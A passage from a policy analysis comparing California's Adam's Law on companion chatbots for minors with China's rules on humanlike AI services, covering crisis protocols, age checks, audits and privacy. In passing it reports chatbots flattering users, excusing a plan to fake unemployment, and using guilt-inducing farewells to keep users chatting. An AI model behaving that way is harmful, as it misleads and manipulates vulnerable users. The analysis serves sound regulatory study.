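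The list also covers sycophancy more narrowly than the June draft did. Under the draft, a reply was sycophantic if it validated the user's preferences or desires and its main purpose or effect was to increase engagement. Sycophancy counted as excessive if it was likely to impair the user's ability to make decisions. The final text covers "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". An auditor can look for praise in a reply, whereas the draft would have required proof of the reply's purpose or its effect on the child.

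But a chatbot can agree with a bad plan without praising anyone. The model that excused faking unemployment in the Stanford study used little flattery. The final wording might not cover a similar reply to a teenager unless the plan involved something else on the list, such as self-harm.

### Parent or helpline

A company that lets children use its product must have a crisis protocol that refers them to a helpline or similar service. If the company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things. It can notify a linked parent as soon as practicable, unless this would put the child at risk of serious harm, and tell the child it is doing so. Or it can offer a quick, direct connection to 988, the US crisis line, or an equivalent.

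When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, a company can comply with Adam's Law by providing a call button, without alerting a parent before the harm happens. The company is required to tell a parent only if it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, and doing so is practicable. Some press reports describe a stronger rule. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, wrote that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

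The choice helps a child with an abusive parent, like the fictional Amara in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests. It also limits the harm when a filter wrongly flags a conversation, since an unnecessary call button does much less damage than an unnecessary alert to the family. A direct connection is easier to use than the written suggestions that OpenAI says Adam received, but a child in despair still has to press the button, and doing so doesn't bring anyone to them in person.

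For most children with a linked parent, the law should have required both actions and kept the exception for dangerous homes. The law requires neither action when a child threatens somebody else, because the crisis protocol covers only suicide and self-harm.

### How a company learns that a user is a child

Companies can either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. A company that chose the second option would have to limit adults to two hours a day until it actually knew they were adults, so most will probably check ages.

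For apps, the law relies on the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), which takes effect in January 2027. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that an operating system must ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account and pass an age bracket to each app. When an app receives this signal, the law treats its developer as knowing the user's age range.

If a browser does not send a signal, the company must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, for which the state's attorney general has proposed detailed rules. The draft rules accept facial age estimation, government identity documents and cryptographic proofs that reveal only whether the user is a minor. They reject a user's own statement of age.

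AB 1043 doesn't require anyone to verify the age entered when a device is set up. A 15-year-old who set up her own phone as a 19-year-old's could therefore get the adult version of a chatbot through the app, though the same claim wouldn't be enough in a browser. The age signal should work better for younger children, whose parents usually set up the device.

EFF argues that AB 1043 is unconstitutional because it leads services to block young people from lawful speech. It also says age gates burden adults and small developers, and that no method of checking age is perfect for privacy and access. Industry groups prefer AB 1043's age signal to the alternatives. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the signal because companies wouldn't have to build a second system for checking age.

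EFF's privacy objection applies more strongly to face scans and identity documents than to a signal that reveals only an age bracket. But if a court struck down AB 1043, companies would probably have to use those more intrusive methods for apps too, because Adam's Law makes them the fallback.

### Duties that still need a classifier

The defaults need no judgement about what a child has written. Several other duties do.

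| Duty | What the company has to detect |
|---|---|
| Memory off for under-16s, notifications off, time limits, reminders that the chatbot is AI | The user's age |
| Referral to a crisis service | A child who may be suicidal or self-harming |
| Parental notice or direct helpline connection | A credible and imminent threat |
| Memory left on by default from age 16 | Usually, conversations about high-risk topics |
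| Preventing the 14 behaviours | What the chatbot says, sometimes over many conversations |

The duty to act on an imminent threat is also weak because it begins only when the company "determines" that such a threat exists. If a company's classifier misses Adam's last photograph, as his family says OpenAI's did, the company has made no determination and the duty does not begin. A high threshold or a slow review would also make the duty arise less often. The general duty to maintain a crisis protocol limits this loophole, since a protocol that rarely led to anyone being identified as at risk would be hard to defend as adequate.

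Training can substantially reduce the 14 behaviours, but a company would still need a classifier, or people reading samples, to check whether it had worked. At the error rates assumed in the first section, most of the classifier's self-harm alarms would be false. That is a good reason to set firm limits on how long a child can use the product and what it remembers, since these still protect a child whom the classifier misses.

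### Testing before release and auditing afterwards

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company that allows children to use it must assess the risks to them, document its tests and take reasonable steps to address the risks it finds. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. The April 2025 GPT-4o update would probably have counted as a substantial change. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy then, and the rule would at least have required the company to record how it had checked for psychological harm.

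An independent auditor must later report whether the company has set up suitable policies and followed them. For existing products, the first audit is due by 1 January 2029, with another every two years. A riskier new version needs an audit before release. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. (The law contains two versions of the audit section, and the fate of another bill, AB 1405, decides which applies, but these dates are the same in both.)

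The exemption saves start-ups a large expense, but it also covers many companion apps. The new owner of Character.AI won the service with a bid of just over $32 million, so it is very unlikely to have revenue of $500 million. For several years, the auditors will mostly examine general-purpose assistants from large companies, while specialised apps built around users' emotional attachment go unaudited.

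### How would an auditor test "excessive praise"?

An auditor could start with schoolwork. Teachers grade 100 children's essays, the auditor submits each one from a test account registered to a child, and raters who don't know the grades score the praise in the replies from 1 to 5. The auditor then fits a line:

praise = *a* + *b* × grade.

If *b* is close to zero, the chatbot praises weak and strong essays about equally. If *a* is very high, it praises everything heavily. The auditor can't tell from either number how much praise is too much, so they also need a comparison, such as experienced teachers' comments on the same essays. Good teachers know that a seven-year-old's first story deserves more encouragement than its grade suggests.

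The auditor would have to test responses to risky plans, such as giving up medication or cutting off friends, as well as essays. The plans are harder to test because any praise for them may be too much. Some tests should be long, because flattery can build up over a conversation. All of them should use the app that children use, since the same model can behave differently through a developer's connection.

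The raters will disagree, as OpenAI's clinicians did, so the auditor should report how often they agree. The sample also has to be large. If the raters read 300 replies and find no excessive praise, the true rate could still be 1%, because

0.99^300 ≈ 5%,

which means that a chatbot with that rate would pass such a test about one time in 20.

Adam's Law requires the auditor to describe the company's safeguards and the tests behind them, but it sets no pass mark. A company could therefore get a good report by faithfully following a weak policy. The public sees only a high-level summary, and the attorney general needs a specific reason to obtain the full report.

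### Penalties and family lawsuits

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost a company $50 million. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the company intended harm, as they would under the Texas ban.

Families can sue too, but only over the crisis protocol, the safeguards and defaults, the notices that the chatbot is AI, and the 14 behaviours. They can't sue over a poor risk assessment or a missed age check. They can recover actual damages and legal costs, and ask for a court order or other relief. A claim for emotional harm requires serious emotional distress. The June draft also listed punitive damages, but the final text doesn't mention them.

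Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that amendments made days before the bill passed narrowed the situations in which families could sue. Sam Altman had reportedly tried to lobby Newsom shortly before the vote, but it is unclear whether OpenAI influenced those changes.

### Six months with fewer duties toward minors

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three duties toward known minors and replaces them with its own. The deletion has no delayed start, so it takes effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027, but the replacements don't begin until 1 July. During those six months, neither statute will require a company to remind a child to take a break or to take specific measures against sexually explicit chats.

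SB 243's crisis protocol still covers users of every age, and companies must still disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it human. The duty to determine users' ages isn't delayed, so from January some companies will have to find out which users are children several months before they must give those children most of the new protections.

The gap looks like a side effect of simplifying the law. TechNet, a technology trade group, had complained that companies would face two overlapping sets of rules for minors, and lawmakers removed the older set. The twin bill can't fill the gap, because its backers shelved it on 30 August, according to CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026). A company that already shows break reminders has little reason to remove them for half a year. But a child harmed in those months could not sue under the deleted rules. The legislature could prevent this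 with a short bill delaying the deletion.

### Objections from both sides

Industry groups argued that the limits don't fit general-purpose assistants. The law defines a companion chatbot by what a system can do, so it probably covers ChatGPT as well as apps sold as companions. TechNet gave the example of a 17-year-old using an assistant for schoolwork. A parent can lift the limit, but a student whose parents won't link an account can't get it lifted, even for a long history project. Exempting schoolwork would help that student, but it would require a classifier to decide what counts as schoolwork, and Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork.

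The industry coalition also asked lawmakers to wait and learn from SB 243. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the coalition said SB 243 would not take effect until July 2027, although only its reporting duty starts then. Waiting would probably have taught lawmakers little, because the reports will count referrals without separating children from adults or showing what happened after each referral.

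The free-speech objection is stronger. The list of behaviours restricts what the chatbot says, so a court should find it harder to uphold than the time limits and notification settings, which apply whatever the chatbot says. The Senate committee's First Amendment analysis covered the required notices and the advertising rules but did not cover the list.

The Assembly committee's staff replied that the state can restrict an AI system operating on its own, and that the bill mostly covers speech that would get an adult into legal trouble if said to a child. That is true of sexual content and encouragement of suicide, but adults don't get sued for flattering a child or claiming to understand her. If a court struck down the entries on flattery and claims of understanding, the law's severability clause should preserve the defaults.

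Some child advocates thought the bill was too weak. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego's law school opposed it in April. By July, the institute was offering to support the bill if lawmakers clearly banned simulated intimacy, affection and friendship, as a New York bill did. The final law covers romance, claims of a special relationship and encouragement of emotional reliance, but still permits a chatbot to act as a friend.

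A ban on simulated friendship would remove more of the attachment that kept Sewell on Character.AI, and it would be simpler than deciding when warmth has led to reliance. But it would be hard to apply to an ordinary assistant, because a kind reply to a lonely child can look like friendship. Limiting the ban to products sold as companions would avoid much of that difficulty.

Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, wanted the protections to apply to adults too. Lawmakers let companies decide whether to extend them, so an adult in the same condition as Adam will usually be protected only by SB 243's crisis protocol.

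## China's rules for humanlike AI services

Unlike Adam's Law, China's rules on humanlike AI services cover adults as well as children. They target both suicide and emotional dependence. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published a draft on 27 December 2025. It issued the final text jointly with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. The draft required a person to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide, but the final text drops that requirement.

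China's Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to provide sustained emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. A company with a general assistant may therefore be able to avoid the rules by removing its characters, and several companies did roughly that.

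### From draft to final text

The table compares the draft rules, published in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), with the final text, as translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

| | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| User speaks of suicide or self-harm | A person takes over the chat, and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company intervenes, for example by offering help, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
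| Dependence | The company assesses users' emotions and how dependent they are | The company identifies risks to users and warns those who show signs of dependence |
| Minors | Emotional companionship only with a guardian's consent | No virtual relatives or partners. Under 14, other humanlike services need a guardian's consent |
| Older users | No simulated relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
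| Emergency contacts | Minors and older users must give one | Companies must ask all users for a guardian or emergency contact |
| Major safety risks | The company restricts or suspends a user who presents one, and reports it to the authorities | The company restricts or suspends a service that presents one |
| Fines under the rules themselves | None | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* calls the looser requirements a pragmatic way to keep the aim while giving companies some flexibility. The change to the duty on major safety risks also matters for privacy, because the draft could have required companies to report users to the state for what they told a chatbot. The final text contains no such general duty.

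### What the duties bind

| Duty in the final text | What it binds | Adults? |
|---|---|---|
| No content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide or self-harm, or that incites crime | Output | Yes |
| No manipulation into unreasonable decisions that harm the user's interests | Output and design | Yes |
| No excessive accommodation that creates dependence and damages real relationships | Output and design | Yes |
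| No service whose goal is to replace social contact, control users' minds or cause addiction | Design | Yes |
| Stop when the user asks to leave | Design | Yes |
| Reminder after every two hours of continuous use | Design | Yes |
| Pop-up saying the content is AI-generated when a user shows signs of dependence | Response after detection | Yes |
| Calming messages and encouragement to seek help when a user shows extreme emotion | Response after detection | Yes |
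| Intervention and a call to a guardian or emergency contact when a life is clearly at risk | Response after detection | Yes |
| Minor mode, and no virtual relatives or partners | Design, once the company has identified a minor | No |
| Safety assessment | Design and the company's procedures | Covers the whole service |

Adam's Law requires reasonable measures against harmful replies to children. The Chinese rules ban the content outright, so a single reply that hinted at suicide could break them, however carefully the company had trained its model. California's vetoed AB 1064 had a similar problem, although a Chinese regulator can start with a warning and an order to fix the fault.

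Read literally, the ban on excessive accommodation applies only to flattery that both causes dependence or addiction and harms the user's relationships. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o flattered nearly everyone, but it would have broken this rule only where it had both effects.

The rule on ending a session is better aimed. A company must end the session promptly when a user asks by button, voice or keyword, and may not keep the user there by continuing the conversation. The guilt-inducing farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded would seem to break this rule. The rule protects adults, and enforcing it doesn't require anyone to judge the user's state of mind.

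The two-hour reminder is much weaker than California's default limits for children, because the user can dismiss it and carry on. In minor mode, a company must also offer time limits and let guardians receive risk alerts, see a summary of use, block particular characters and restrict spending.

Detecting dependence in adults is harder, since the rules don't define it. Hours of use are easy to count but an unreliable sign, because a housebound person may benefit from talking to a chatbot all day, while someone who uses one for only an hour each night may give up his friends to do so. A company could set a low threshold for dependence because the rules require only a pop-up in response. However, like Character.AI's notices, the pop-up may do little for attached users who already know they are talking to AI.

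Companies must carry out a safety assessment before launching a humanlike service or adding related features, after a major technical change, and on reaching 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users. They must send the provincial internet regulator a report covering how they identify and handle users in extreme situations, how long people use the service, and users' ages. App stores must check that a company has done the assessment and refuse or remove apps that break the rules. The thresholds cover small companion apps that California exempts from audits until 2032, but the assessment comes from the company or goes through the state, and the rules don't require an independent auditor.

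### What a human handover would take

The draft required staff to take over the conversation when a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm. It didn't specify how quickly staff had to take over, what training they needed or how many a company should employ.

The first section's filter flags 11,335 people a week in a service with a million weekly users. If every flag led to a handover lasting 30 minutes, the average number under way at any moment would be

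flags per minute × minutes per handover = 1.12 × 30 ≈ 34.

Having 34 people on duty around the clock would not be enough, because the flags would arrive unevenly. In a standard queueing model, about 95% of users would have to wait, typically for more than an hour. With 46 people on duty, only about 3% would have to wait. That would take about 190 full-time staff, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave, and they would spend most of their time on false alarms.

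A small service with 100,000 weekly users would need eight people on duty, almost twice as many per user as a larger service, because a small team has less slack when two crises happen at once.

A company could have reviewers check each flag for five minutes before anyone took over. On the first section's assumptions, the number on duty would fall from 46 to about 20, including the reviewers. But a user who has just said he is about to hurt himself would wait at least five minutes, with the chatbot still answering. The draft's trigger was also narrower than the filter's, as it covered only explicit statements, so the true numbers might be lower. (Every figure here depends on the assumed 1% false alarm rate and the 30 minutes.)

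Handing the chat over to a trained person, if done well, has advantages over ending it, as the Raines want. The user still has someone to talk to, and that person can ask whether he is safe, which a classifier can't. But a user who confided in a machine because he couldn't face a human being may log off when a stranger who has read the conversation takes over.

### Calling a relative

The final text spares companies the cost of having a person take over the conversation, but it still requires them to call a guardian or emergency contact, which may be the more drastic step. The rules require the call only when the user's words or behaviour clearly show a threat to life or health, or when the user faces or has suffered a major financial loss. The filter described in the first section is wrong too often to trigger these calls by itself. In practice, a company would still need human reviewers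 to decide whether a threat is clear.

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact works only for adults who choose to name someone. The Chinese approach should reach more of the people who would never have done so, provided they don't enter a false number. But it takes the choice away from adults, and its article on emergencies, unlike Adam's Law, has no exception for a contact who is dangerous to the user, such as a violent husband. The Chinese text requires only that companies respect privacy while identifying risks, which gives a user in that situation little protection.

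### The characters that disappeared

The most visible change came before the rules took effect. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists what each company did with its "agents", here meaning characters that users had created.

| Product | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Withdrew agents on 30 June |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Withdrew agents on 15 July, with old chats readable until 15 October |
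| Qianwen, or Qwen (Alibaba) | Withdrew agents in stages or on a revised date, 10 or 15 July |
| Maoxiang (ByteDance) | Stayed open, with two-hour reminders and blocks on interaction in minor mode |
| Xingye | Stayed open. Minor mode required a guardian's details and closed from 22:00 to 06:00 |
| Zhumengdao | Stayed open, and announced stronger protection for minors and clearer AI labels |

Caixin Global (2026) reported that the rules had prompted Alibaba and ByteDance to disable these features, but Yuan and colleagues warn that the timing alone doesn't prove this. The rules don't ban virtual partners for adults, and some users suspected that ByteDance wanted to move them to a more profitable product, since Doubao's notice directed them to Maoxiang to create new characters. General assistants dropped their companions while specialised companion apps kept theirs, which gave attached users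 a reason to move to products built around attachment.

Press reports of Doubao's notice appeared by 4 July, 11 days before the shutdown. The rules require advance notice where possible but set no minimum period. Just Security reported that some of the lost characters imitated dead relatives or partners, and that some parents were relieved. Yuan and colleagues analysed 89 posts and more than 3,400 comments and replies on the social network RedNote. Users exported chats, moved to other apps or tried to rebuild a companion on their own computers, but a saved chat history often didn't bring back the character they knew.

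Many of these users accepted some regulation and proposed identity checks, time reminders, stronger protection for minors and longer notice, but they objected to treating adults like children. One argued that people turn to AI when other support is unavailable, so removing it can leave them with even less support. People who post about a loss are likely to be the most upset, and the study didn't measure self-harm, so it can't show whether the withdrawals made users safer or put some at greater risk.

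The fines are trivial for a company like ByteDance, but regulators can also stop a service or have an app store remove it, which is a much stronger threat.

### The regulator's reasons and the price in privacy

*New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) reports that the regulator's stated aims are to promote the industry's healthy development, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect people's rights. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (Xinhua, 2026) makes a more specific case, citing a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people. That is worrying if the answers were sincere, but the survey covered minors and measured a preference rather than dependence, so it is weak support for monitoring dependence in adults.

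The Decoder's *China proposes rules to combat AI companion addiction* described the draft's duty to assess emotions and dependence as a new layer of psychological monitoring. The final wording is milder, but a company can hardly spot extreme emotion without analysing private conversations. It must also register users, collect an emergency contact and keep network logs, so a record of a user's distress may be easy to link to their name. However, users can copy and delete their chats, and companies need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information, unless other laws or regulations provide otherwise.

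The privacy problem is more serious because the same article that bans encouragement of suicide also bans political content. Companies may not generate anything that incites subversion, violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for histories that contradict its own. The draft banned fewer kinds of political content. Companies must also choose training data that fits socialist core values. A filter for suicidal messages and a filter for dissent can run on the same system, so users can't tell which one is being applied to their messages. The ban on inciting crime can also cover political speech, since some of it is criminal in China. A government could adopt the protections against self-harm without the political rules, because none of those protections depends on them.

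Xin Yanyan, a researcher at a Fudan University centre on AI governance, broadly supports the rules but thinks regulators still have to work out how far companies should intervene against a user's wishes (Legal Affairs Reference, *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy*, 2026). In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), which compares the draft rules with US law, Xin argues that the US leaves the user's relationship with the AI to the user and steps in only for extremes such as suicide, while China regulates the relationship itself. Adam's Law has since made that contrast less true for children, though it still holds for adults in California.

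Two Chinese legal scholars, 董 and 汪 (2026), also criticise the drafting. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, they argue that the definitions are loose, the responsible parties are unclear, and the test of who is vulnerable is too simple. They want mental state to count, which would direct protection to suicidal adults as well as to minors. But companies would then have to identify which users were mentally ill, which would require closer monitoring. SESEC, a European body that follows Chinese standards, expected national standards to supply the detail that the draft lacked. Until regulators define dependence, each company has to choose its own threshold or remove its humanlike characters.
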